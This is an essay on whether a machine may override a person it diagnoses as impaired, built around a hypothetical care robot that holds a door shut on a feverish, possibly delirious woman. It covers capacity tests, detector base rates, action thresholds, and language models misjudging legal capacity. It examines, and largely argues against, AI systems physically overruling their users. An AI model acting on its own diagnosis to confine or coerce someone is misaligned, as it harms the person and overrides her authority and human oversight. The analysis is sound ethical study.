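# When a machine overrides a person it judges to be malfunctioning, and what consent can justify

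## The question and the argument for override

A machine overrides a person when it stops, replaces or prevents what that person is doing or has chosen to do. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, lists underwater, land and air vehicles that can already override a human operator's instructions. In a narrower and harder class of cases, the machine overrides a person because of a machine diagnosis, which is its own judgement, from sensors or conversation, that she is in an impaired or dangerous state. Whether anything can justify such an override, and how far her consent can justify it, are questions for medical ethics and law as much as for engineering.

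In a hypothetical case, a household robot looks after a 79-year-old woman who lives alone. At two o'clock on a January night, she gets out of bed, puts a coat over her nightdress and goes to the front door. The robot has recorded a temperature of 39.2 °C and a fast pulse. For an hour she has been talking about catching a train to her sister, who is dead according to the robot's records. The robot's program classifies her as having delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that is common in older people with an infection. The robot holds the door shut, and does not open it when she orders it to.

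A storyboard from TU Delft's *Design Patterns* (2022) shows a similar case, in which a humanoid robot tries to persuade a person with dementia to stay in the building and alerts a caretaker when it cannot do enough. Holding the door goes further than this design, which relies on talk and on a human who can step in.

### Four steps, and what can go wrong at each

The event at the door has four steps: sensing, diagnosis, action and release.

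The robot's sensing can fail because an instrument gives a false reading, for example when she has been lying against a hot-water bottle. It can also fail because the robot lacks a relevant sensor. If she is leaving because she smells gas and the robot can't detect gas, it may misjudge the situation even if every reading it takes is correct.

A diagnosis can be wrong even when the data are perfect. Fever and talk of a dead sister fit delirium, but they also fit a clear-headed woman with a fever who has called a friend from church "my sister" for forty years. If she means that friend, the robot's diagnosis is a false positive, because she is not malfunctioning.

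Overriding a person may do harm even when the diagnosis is right. June Andrews' *Freedom to roam with dementia* warns families that if they lock the door, the person will probably try harder to get out and take her feelings out on the carer. If the carer is a robot, a frail woman can break her wrist wrestling with it.

Release gets the least attention of the four. Her fever may drop while the door stays shut, because nobody wrote a rule for ending the intervention. A well woman would say "I am perfectly well, open this door," but a delirious woman might say it too. A program that counts protest as agitation makes matters worse, because it treats her best evidence against the diagnosis as further support for it. The hold needs some way to end that doesn't depend on the original judgement, such as a time limit, a fresh test or a person on the telephone.

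Mirsky describes a five-step model for a machine that disobeys well. The machine holds standing goals, such as the safety of the person it serves, interprets her immediate command, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against the goals and, if they conflict, mediates by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or overriding. The model has no step for releasing control after an override. It also has the machine check her plan without assessing her state of mind. A guide dog that refuses to walk in front of a car doesn't judge whether its owner is confused, which is much of the guide dog's appeal as a model for machines.

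### A ladder of interventions

Holding the door is one of several things the robot could do.

| Intervention | At the front door | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The robot tells her that she has a fever and that it is freezing outside | Everything she could do before |
| Refuse to help | It will not fetch her shoes or order a taxi | Leave without its help |
| Call a human | It rings her daughter or the emergency services | Leave, until someone arrives |
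| Block one act | It holds the front door | Move about the house, telephone, try another exit |
| Restrain | It grips her arms | Speak and protest |
| Disable | It injects a sedative | Nothing, until the drug wears off |

The order is rough. A call to the emergency services can end with strangers carrying her out of the house, which she may mind far more than a stuck door. Blocking the front door takes away only one route if the back door is open, but the same act confines her if there is no other way out. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) count both a patient "locked into a room" and a patient whom staff hold down on a bed as victims of coercion by direct force.

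Interventions at the same height on the ladder also differ in whether she can call them off. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, imagines a robot that calls the emergency services after an apparent fall unless its user tells it not to within ten seconds. He contrasts this "opt out" design with a "no way out" design, such as a location tracker that the user cannot switch off. An intervention is overridable if she can cancel it at once and final if she cannot cancel it. The held door is final for her, even if her daughter could release it by phone.

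Asking "Are you sure?" is also near the bottom of the ladder. In the toy models of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the robot has reason to ask because the command may be a mistake, and obeying an irreversible command takes away the person's chance to change her mind. As her error rate rises in these models, the robot can at first ask more often and then less, because someone who errs a great deal may also fail to confirm a correct command. If that carries over to real people, asking for confirmation helps least when the person's orders are most in doubt.

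### Refusing an order, and protecting whom

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) is about refusal. One of its examples is a robot that will not bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. He can still get the beer himself, so the refusal leaves him with the same options he would have if he owned no robot. The woman at the door has fewer options than if she owned no robot, because without it she would be in the street by now. This is the difference between refusing an order and overriding a person, and Mirsky's scale of disobedience puts the two at different levels. A guide dog that stands still at the kerb is at level two, and one that takes control of the path by pulling its handler away from an obstacle is at level three.

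The test gives the wrong result when a person depends on the machine. Suppose the robot controls an electric lock on a woman's front door and does not unlock it. The test counts this as a refusal because the robot has not moved, but she still cannot leave. DeGrazia and Millum face a parallel difficulty with a pharmacist who withholds needed medicine until the patient pays a bribe. The pharmacist is threatening the patient, even though he leaves him no worse off than before. They solve this by comparing the patient's position with what he should have had. By that measure, the robot has overridden the woman, because she should have a way out of her own house.

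The case for override depends as much on whom the machine protects as on what it does. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user overrule a machine's refusal if the danger is to herself, but not if it is to people nearby, who have had no chance to consent to the risk. They depart from this rule when a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go while a driver is running the red light. They conclude that the owner should have no power to command the machine, although he is the one about to step into the road. The two positions can probably be reconciled because the owner does not know about the car and would be unlikely to insist if he did.

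The woman at the door endangers herself if she goes out in slippers. If she is holding car keys, she also endangers other people on the road, and the case for stopping her no longer depends on her being incapable of deciding. DeGrazia and Millum think a hospital may require isolation of a patient with infectious tuberculosis because of the risk to other patients, which is a reason that applies however clear his mind is. This argument does require a real danger to others. An operator (the person or body that deploys the machine and answers for what it does) may have a third motive, fear of a lawsuit, but holding the door shut for that reason protects neither the woman nor the public.

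### Autonomy, consent and paternalism

A person is autonomous when she governs her own life and body by her own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that these reasons must not be the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. DeGrazia and Millum's conditions for a single autonomous action are that she acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficiently free of controlling influences, and that she decided, or could have decided, in the light of her values. An adult who is generally autonomous can therefore do something that is not autonomous, for example when she is heavily drugged or furiously angry, and plausibly when she has a high fever. Bad judgement does not make an action non-autonomous, since a right to govern one's own life would be worth very little if it covered only sensible decisions.

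Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, valid consent requires that she be capable of autonomous decision-making, consent voluntarily and understand what she is authorising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent also applies to a particular act under a particular description. If the woman agreed last spring to let the robot take her temperature at night, she did not thereby agree to let it keep her indoors.

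Paternalism is interference with a person against her will for her own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* the analysis has three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without her consent, and the one who interferes does so only because he believes it will promote her welfare, interests or values. The held door meets all three if the robot's only purpose is to keep her safe. On John Stuart Mill's view, as the same entry reports it, the burden of proof falls on the paternalist when the other party is an adult of sound mind, and on the objector when she is a child. A machine diagnosis goes to work on exactly that phrase, "of sound mind". Whoever makes the diagnosis is in a position to shift the burden of proof, and at the front door the party making it is also the party holding the handle. (The varieties of paternalism come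 under "Paternalism by machines".)

### The argument in five premises

It is easy to feel the pull of the robot's side. Nobody else is awake. A robot that opens the door on command has helped a sick woman out into the frost, and Slavkovik and colleagues are surely right that a machine which always does as people tell it may be unsafe. Set out in full, the argument for holding the door is this:

1. The person is malfunctioning in a way that bears on this decision.
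2. The diagnosis is reliable enough for this act.
3. Her refusal does not settle the matter, because she lacks the capacity to decide, or consented earlier, or because her own good or the good of others justifies overruling her.
4. The act is necessary and proportionate.
5. The machine or its operator has the authority to act, and someone can stop it.
6. Therefore, the machine may override her.

In this argument, a malfunction is a failure of a bodily or mental function, not an unwise, immoral or disobedient choice. The malfunction must also be relevant to the decision in question. A broken wrist, for example, has no bearing on whether a person may go out. DeGrazia and Millum present the case for treating competence as varying by decision, so that a person may be fit to choose her clothes but unfit to plan her retirement. The section "What it means to say a person is malfunctioning" covers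 the tests that doctors and courts use.

The most important words in the premise about reliability are "for this act", because the evidence a robot needs depends on the harm it would do if it were wrong. Wrongly warning a healthy woman about a fever wastes a few seconds of her night, while wrongly holding her door shut imprisons her. Evidence that is good enough for the warning can therefore be far too weak to justify holding the door.

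Her refusal carries more weight than the third premise suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent describes a patient who turns down safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, with no time left to correct him. His decision is uninformed and so not autonomous, but medical practice still forbids staff to strap him to the bed and operate. The entry concludes that a refusal of bodily intervention often still counts even when the person lacks the capacity or information to give valid consent. So even if she cannot decide for herself, it does not follow that the robot may use force. When a patient lacks capacity, authority normally passes to instructions the patient gave in advance or to someone who speaks for them, not to whatever person or machine is nearby.

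An override is unnecessary if something lower on the ladder would have worked. Formosa imagines a robot that detects very strong emotion in its user and refuses to carry out a serious command until the user has had time to calm down. DeGrazia and Millum see nothing objectionable in a dentist who postpones an extraction to make sure a patient who wants no anaesthetic understands what he is asking for. Both examples favour delay, but the dentist and Formosa's robot delay only their own actions. The robot at the door uses force to delay what the person is doing, which needs its own justification even if the delay is short.

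Some would reject the fourth premise for any physical hold, however brief. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, part of a catalogue of values for robot design, states that a robot never physically constrains or forces its user. The catalogue cites studies in which participants accepted repeated reminders to take medication but rejected physical restraint, even as a means of helping. It also records a fear that robot care could leave people confined in their own homes. These opinions concern robots in general, and the participants might have made an exception for a delirious woman in January. Still, the opinions show that a designer cannot assume the public would agree. The section "Restraint and force" covers the legal limits.

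Being right does not by itself confer authority. A passing stranger who correctly recognised the woman's delirium would not gain a general power to run her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* states the claim that would count against him, which is that any exercise of power over what she does within her own sphere is illegitimate unless she authorises it. Mirsky's safeguard is to give human designers ultimate control over the thresholds at which a machine acts. That may constrain the design, but it does not help the woman in the hallway, who needs someone able to open the door tonight.

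The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 59 per cent confident of all five (0.9⁵). This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent. One faulty thermometer, for example, can undermine both the diagnosis and the case for necessity. A failed premise also does not prove that the robot should open the door and do nothing more. Reliability and proportion are relative to the act, so the argument must be assessed separately for each intervention on the ladder. Evidence too weak to justify holding the door may be strong enough to justify waking her daughter.

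## What it means to say a person is malfunctioning

A pump malfunctions when it fails to do what its designer built it to do. Nobody designed the woman at the front door, so saying she is malfunctioning requires some other standard of how a person should work.

### Two accounts of disorder

Christopher Boorse, an American philosopher of medicine, looked for the standard in biology. In "Health as a Theoretical Concept" (1977), he defined the function of an organ or process as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction. On his account, a person has a disease when some part of her performs its function less efficiently than is statistically normal for her sex and age. Whether anyone minds is irrelevant. Jerome Wakefield added a value judgement in "The Concept of Mental Disorder" (1992). He held that a disorder exists when a mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to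 do and the failure harms the person by the standards of her culture.

In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping, and the person loses consciousness within seconds. Both accounts classify this as a disorder. They also classify delirium as one, since attention and orientation fall far below what is normal at any age and the person suffers as a result. A machine can detect fibrillation from an electrical trace, but it would have to recognize delirium mostly from what someone says and does.

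Grief is a harder case. A new widow may hardly sleep or eat for weeks. Wakefield would call this harmful but not a failure of function, provided that grief is how human attachment normally responds to a death. Boorse can reach the same answer, but less neatly. Because the widow sleeps worse than most women her age, he has to say that normal functioning includes a typical response to bereavement.

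Neither Boorse's account nor Wakefield's makes political dissent a disorder. A dissident's opinions may be rare, but sharing the majority's opinions is not a biological function, and the harm she suffers comes from the state. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and sent them to hospital. Both accounts give grounds for calling that diagnosis false as well as abusive. They are less useful as a safeguard, because somebody still has to judge what a healthy mind does. A psychiatrist who thinks that healthy minds accept the government will conclude that a dissident's mind is not working properly.

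A home monitor could simply learn a person's usual pattern and flag departures from it. This design uses the statistical part of Boorse's account but omits biological function. It would flag the delirious woman, the widow, and a neighbour who has started going to political meetings at night.

### Five things a machine could confuse

A person correctly found to have a disorder may still be able to make the decision she faces. In five different situations, the robot could observe the same event, her hand on the door latch after it has advised her to stay in.

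| What is the case | Example | Does it support the first premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily failure | She has a fever | Only if it affects her ability to make this decision |
| Lack of decision-making capacity | She cannot weigh the fact that it is freezing | Yes, for this decision |
| Irrational choice | She goes out at night because her horoscope favours it | No |
| Wrongful choice | She is going to let down a neighbour's tyres | No, though the neighbour's interests may justify stopping her |
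| Disobedience | She ignores her daughter's instruction to stay indoors | No |

More than one row can apply to her at once. An irrational choice can be a reason to look into her capacity, but it doesn't establish that she lacks it. Serious illness is also weak evidence of incapacity. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (2007), a systematic review of 37 papers, found that the median proportion of patients who lacked capacity to decide about treatment was 29 per cent, and that most psychiatric in-patients could make such decisions.

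Doctors have mistaken disobedience for illness before. In 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. A program makes the same mistake if it counts protest as agitation.

### The capacity test at the front door

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, has a test for the second row of the table. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she fails at any one of four tasks: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating her decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this a "functional" test because it concerns how she decides rather than what she decides.

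Under section 1 of the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. Others must presume that she has capacity until they establish otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. Under section 2, the inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Nobody may infer the inability merely from her age, her appearance, or a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. A disorder in Boorse's or Wakefield's sense could be the cause that section 2 requires, but the inability needs separate evidence.

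If the robot has to apply this test, the decision in question is whether to go out now, on foot, in January, not whether she can go on living alone.

1. **Understanding.** The robot tells her in short sentences that it is four degrees below zero, that she has a fever and that no train runs before six. The Act requires an explanation suited to her circumstances, so the robot should first check that she has her hearing aids in. She replies, "Below zero, yes, and I'm boiling." She has understood.
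2. **Retaining.** A few minutes later she can still say how cold it is. Retaining the information for a short period is enough, so it doesn't matter if she has forgotten by breakfast.
3. **Using or weighing.** The robot asks what she will do until six. She says that her sister is at the gate with the tickets. She looks through the window, agrees that nobody is there, and then says that her sister will be cross at having to wait. She has the facts and cannot bring them to bear on her plan.
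4. **Communicating.** "Open this door" is perfectly clear.
5. **Cause.** The fever and the sudden onset point to delirium, and a temporary disturbance counts.

Based on these answers, she probably lacks the capacity to make this decision. The finding may not last, because delirium fluctuates. The delirium may also be treatable, and *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for doctors, includes finding and treating reversible causes as part of the assessment.

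In a second version of the case, she gives one different answer. Asked what she will do until six, she says that the station has a heated waiting room, that she would rather sit there than lie awake, and that the friend she calls her sister arrives on the first train. It's a poor plan for a woman with a temperature of 39.2 °C, but she has weighed the facts, so the rule about unwise decisions protects her. Her temperature, her pulse, the hour and the coat over the nightdress are the same in both versions. Only the conversation differs, so a robot that diagnoses from sensors alone cannot apply the test.

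The conversation has its own weakness because the robot supplies the "relevant information". If its records wrongly list the woman's sister as dead, her refusal to believe them will look like a failure to weigh the facts. The robot would do better to rely on things they can both check, such as the frost on the window and the empty gate.

### How far clinicians agree

Experts also often disagree about the task that the delirious woman failed. In *Reliability of Mental Capacity Assessments in Psychiatric In-patients*, Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers assess the same 55 newly admitted patients at a London hospital, one to seven days apart. Each interviewer combined a structured interview of about 20 minutes with an ordinary clinical one, then judged whether the patient could make a decision about treatment. The interviewers agreed in 91 per cent of cases, which gave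 a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement was lower when assessors had less information. Four senior clinicians who read only the transcripts of one interviewer's sessions reached an average kappa of 0.60 with her. For the other interviewer's sessions, they also had summaries of about 200 words on each patient's history, and average agreement rose to 0.84, although by then they had had more practice. Agreement between the interviewers and the staff treating the patients was only 0.51. The sample also excluded patients whom staff judged too disturbed to take part, but a robot facing a delirious woman could not exclude her.

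When the raters discussed the cases they had disagreed on, they found that some of them accepted a few flashes of good reasoning as enough to show capacity, while others treated anything beyond trivial inconsistency as disqualifying. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how inconsistent a person can be and still be in charge of her own life. A designer who sets a numerical threshold takes a side, perhaps without noticing. The raters also saw that they were probably biased towards finding capacity in patients who agreed to treatment, which suggests that experts too can confuse disobedience with incapacity.

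Agreement can be much worse without a structured interview. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a review for psychiatrists, describes a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed no better than chance. Structured instruments don't guarantee agreement either. In *Agreement Between Instruments for Rating Treatment Decisional Capacity*, Gurrera, Karel and colleagues (2007) compared three instruments on 79 people in a study of mild to moderate dementia and found only fair agreement about overall capacity.

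When doctors in general hospitals misjudge a patient's capacity to decide on treatment, they mostly mistake an incapable patient for a capable one. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients admitted to acute medical wards* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 consecutive patients on one ward. Measured against a senior psychiatrist's judgement, experienced clinicians recognised 57.1 per cent of the incapable patients and 96.5 per cent of the capable ones. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011) reviewed 43 studies. According to Physician's Weekly, the review found that physicians identified only 42 per cent of incapacity but were usually right when they did diagnose it.

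### Language models as assessors

Language models may lean the other way in borderline cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) wrote anonymous case descriptions from the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital board of three specialists, leaving out the board's conclusions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then chose among five outcomes for each case, ranging from full guardianship to none.

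The models' agreement with the board ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.73, and the most accurate model matched it in 86.3 per cent of cases. That is a good result, but always answering "full guardianship" would have matched the board in 65.8 per cent. In 27 cases, the board had recommended a form of guardianship that Turkish law grants at the person's own request, on grounds such as old age or serious illness. The models got only about 30 per cent of these right, usually because they recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder instead. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models give too much weight to the diagnosis and too little to the abilities a person still has. The test is also partly at fault because, as they note, the case descriptions omitted whether the person had asked for guardianship, which is legally decisive.

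Two obvious safeguards would have caught few of the models' errors. When the researchers repeated all 234 cases about a month later, the models gave the same answer 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so asking again would mostly have reproduced the same errors. Specialists who checked the models' explanations flagged only four of 702 for recommending full guardianship without clear justification or for neglecting less restrictive options. Evidently, the models often gave plausible explanations even when they chose the wrong category.

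*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, 2025) tested older models on 44 invented yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, six of them on capacity. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack is fully oriented but refuses to go to hospital. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 matched the majority view of five physicians in 27, 26 and 22 cases (kappas of 0.32, 0.14 and 0). The models agreed much more closely with one another (0.73), which suggests that a vote among the three would have repeated a shared mistake. Reworking the prompts raised their agreement with the physicians to between 0.73 and 0.82, but the new prompts were tested on the same 44 cases, so it is unclear how well they would work on others.

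A model's description of a person may also have little to do with its decision about her. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared how 35 physicians and psychologists and seven language models decided on eligibility for support, which is a different task from judging capacity. In both groups, ratings of how well patients functioned were not significantly associated with the decisions. The models also rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the clinicians rated themselves, but this humility was unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were, so a robot that expresses doubt about its diagnosis is not necessarily a more careful judge.

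Machines may do better at the narrower task of reading a bodily state. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making capacity assessments* cites an algorithm that scored surgical patients' pain from their faces and was exactly right in 53 per cent of cases, against 14.9 per cent for nurses. The Turkish results probably overstate how well a robot at a front door would judge capacity, because the models in that study worked from the findings of specialists who had already examined the person. The robot would have to examine the woman itself, at two in the morning, when she wants it out of her way.

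### When the machine is right and the person is deluded

Hoorn (2015), in *Machine medical ethics*, considers why anyone should follow the advice of a robot that has correct medical information and looks after a patient with Alzheimer's disease whose beliefs are false. Being human can't be the basis for trust, since the human is the one who is mistaken. Hoorn doubts that truth can be the basis either, because logical proof rests on principles that people must already accept, and observation relies on biased senses and flawed instruments. He turns to a practical standard, under which people trust whatever delivers good results regularly and predictably. By that standard, a computer may count as morally "better" than a deluded patient, if one ignores degrees of liability.

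A computer may be more predictable than a person even when she is thinking clearly, so its predictability cannot justify transferring her decision to it. A robot's good record gives people a reason to believe what it tells them, but no say over where they go.

*The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, describes a fictional heart patient called Joe, who has early dementia, an implanted defibrillator and a do-not-resuscitate order from some years earlier. He asks his doctor to turn the defibrillator off at the next visit, then changes his mind at home. If Joe's heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, the device may detect it without error. But whether it should restart his heart depends on what he wants and whether he can still decide, which a better sensor could not determine.

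The robot's being right matters because it makes a fair test of capacity possible. If the woman is merely mistaken about the trains, the robot can correct her and let her decide. Her mistake is evidence of incapacity only if she cannot use the correction.

### Difference mistaken for inability

A machine can also go wrong because its designers misunderstood what inability looks like. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) use "ableist paternalism" for well-meant interference that assumes disabled people need help just because they are disabled. They prefer the term "robot-mediated" paternalism, because a robot has no intentions and its behaviour results from a design process involving clinicians, funders and engineers. In their view, designers who think of disability as a defect for technology to fix are more likely to build a robot that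 overrules its user. A robotic wheelchair has particular power to do so because its user depends on it to move.

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, who lives alone after a stroke that has affected her memory, vision and balance. She has refused a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want that either. They would count every alert sent without her consent as paternalistic, and they ask whether her son is overprotecting her out of prejudice about her new impairments.

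Unusual speech or movement can also mislead an assessor. In one of Cairns and colleagues' cases, the raters could not tell whether a patient's odd use of language came from illness or from speaking English as a second language. Burton and colleagues point out that home security systems that identify people by gait can fail to recognise an authorised user whose stride has changed with mood or physical condition. They also warn that intuition is a poor guide when young programmers design for old or infirm people.

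Ghosh and colleagues accept part of a serious objection to this critique. They grant that good care can involve overriding a person's decisions, as carers of people with dementia sometimes have to do for safety. *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* adds that people who have lost capacity may make choices that harm them and don't reflect their own values, which is another reason not to overestimate capacity. Leaving the delirious woman to walk to the station could therefore fail to protect her autonomy as well as her safety. The hospital figures show that this kind of neglect is common even among doctors.

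The critique affects what should count as evidence for the first premise, though it does not show that the premise is always false. A diagnosis, a limp or slow speech may justify asking the woman a question, but can't replace her answer. The critique also favours helping her to decide before anyone takes the decision away from her. As Aydogan and colleagues note, Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has encouraged a shift towards supported decision-making. At the front door, support could mean finding her glasses, turning on the hall light and ringing the friend she says she is going to meet.

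## How reliable a diagnosis must be before a machine acts on it

A detector that correctly clears 99 of every 100 healthy people can still be wrong in most of its alarms, because healthy people may far outnumber those in danger. To judge whether a diagnosis is reliable enough for a particular act, as the second premise requires, an operator needs to know how likely an alarm is to be true and how high that probability must be to justify the act.

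### How many alarms are true

A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of people in the dangerous state whom it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The base rate is the proportion of all the people it monitors who are in the dangerous state. Together they determine the share of alarms that are true, which engineers call precision:

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

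Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 0.15 per cent, or 1.8 million, are in a suicidal crisis. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity flags 1.71 million of them and misses 90,000. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 1,198.2 million users, or about 12 million people. Only about one in eight alarms is true.

Catching every person in crisis (perfect sensitivity) would raise the share of true alarms only to 13 per cent, whereas a specificity of 99.9 per cent would raise it to 59 per cent.

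The base rate in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, it estimated 0.07 per cent. At that rate, only about 6 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the dangerous conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

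Estimates of how many users are in crisis are uncertain because crises are rare. Counting every alarm from the detector in the example as a crisis would put the figure at 1.14 per cent of users, more than seven times the true one. An explicit indicator may also come from someone who is writing a story rather than someone in crisis.

A high specificity can also be misleading, because it is easy to achieve among users who only want a recipe, and little can be inferred from it about how the detector handles people who are sad, sarcastic or ill in some other way. In these harder cases, clinicians' judgment is the standard for a correct answer, and clinicians disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether its models' replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging the replies rather than the users' state of mind,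 but the London study of capacity assessments also found disagreement about patients.

The woman at the front door is more likely to be delirious than a random member of a large population. Suppose that half of all 79-year-olds with a high fever who set out at two in the morning to meet a dead sister are delirious. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, 99 per cent of the robot's alarms about such women would be correct. But the specificity would probably be much lower, because the women in this group who are not delirious closely resemble those who are. If it were 70 per cent, about 76 per cent of the alarms would be correct, and roughly a quarter of the women the robot stopped would be able to decide for themselves.

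### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true. If acting on a true alarm brings an expected benefit of 6 and restraining someone wrongly does a harm of 1, the expected value of acting is 6*p* − (1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is above 1/7, or about 14.3 per cent. In general, if the benefit is *B* and the harm is *H*, the threshold is *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

This calculation assumes that the 6 is a net benefit, after subtracting any harm the restraint does to the person in crisis. If restraint does 1 unit of harm even when the diagnosis is right, and that harm has not been subtracted from the 6, the expected value is 6*p* − 1 and the threshold rises to 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. The chatbot detector, at 12.5 per cent, falls short of both thresholds.

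Most people who talk about suicide in a given week would not die by suicide if nobody intervened, and detention does not save everyone who would, so the figure of 6 for the benefit can't simply be the value of a life.

Milder actions have lower thresholds because a mistake does less harm. The values in this table are invented, and the last column applies them to the chatbot detector.

| Action | Benefit if the alarm is true | Cost if it is false | Threshold | Justified at 12.5 per cent? |
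|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a helpline number | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Alert a friend | 4 | 0.4 | 9.1% | Yes |
| Detain | 6 | 1 | 14.3% | No |
| Detain, counting a cost of 1 even if the alarm is true | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | No |

The same alarm can therefore justify offering someone help without justifying locking her up. (The choice between warning and automatic action in aircraft and cars comes under "Who has the last word between a pilot or driver and the machine", and false shocks from implanted defibrillators under "Consent given in advance".)

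Small changes to the values reverse these results. If the benefit of detention is 8 rather than 6, the threshold in the third row falls to 11.1 per cent and the detector passes. If the harm of a mistaken message to a friend is 0.6 rather than 0.4, the threshold for sending one rises to 13 per cent and the detector fails. There is no agreed unit for comparing a night on a locked ward with a reduced chance of death, but a designer who sets a threshold has made that comparison, even if only by accepting a default setting.

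The formula also compares acting with doing nothing, though other options usually exist. By the table's figures, alerting a friend provides 4 of the 6 units of benefit if the diagnosis is right and does 0.4 units of harm if it is wrong. Detaining the person instead adds only 2 units of benefit and 0.6 units of harm. The threshold for that further step is 0.6 ÷ 2.6, or 23 per cent. Having a gentler option therefore raises the standard of evidence for the harsher one.

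Legal standards of proof imply value judgements too. The balance of probabilities, which the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* uses, is a threshold of 1/2. In this model, that is the right threshold only if a wrongful finding does as much harm as a correct one does good. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91 per cent. A threshold of 1/7, by contrast, allows an operator to restrain up to six people wrongly for each person it restrains rightly.

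Some would reject this trade because the six gain nothing from it and never agreed to bear its burden for a stranger. On their view, passing the threshold is not enough to justify restraint. Failing it still counts against any restraint justified only by its expected benefit, so the calculation is more useful for ruling out an intervention than for justifying one.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots avoid diagnosing people at all and infer only what a response requires. For example, a chatbot can avoid agreeing that someone is persecuting a user without establishing that the user has psychosis. The paper also proposes that assessments expire with the situation, that measures be reversible where possible, and that users be able to disagree and have their disagreement count. This approach works for deciding how to word a reply, because a careful reply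 does little harm to a user who is well. It can't justify detention, which requires a finding about the person. Xu and colleagues concede that current systems do not reliably meet these requirements.

### What OpenAI does with an alarm

OpenAI broadly reserves human review for measures that involve other people. Its current rules appear mainly in its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the company announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end some chats, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

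| Measure | What prompts it | Who takes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Show helplines or urge the user to seek emergency help | Signs of distress or self-harm | The program |
| End the chat | Repeated fixation on hurting someone | The program |
| Alert a trusted contact | A serious concern about self-harm, if the adult user has nominated a contact | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Alert a parent | Possible acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | OpenAI's reviewers |
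| Notify the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI's staff, after which the police decide what to do |

OpenAI's rules do not describe the company calling the emergency services when someone is at risk of suicide. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) gave privacy as the reason. Minors may be an exception, because *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* (Pring, 2025) reported the policy of contacting the police as part of changes aimed mainly at improving their safety. The April 2026 rules mention notifying the police only about harm to others.

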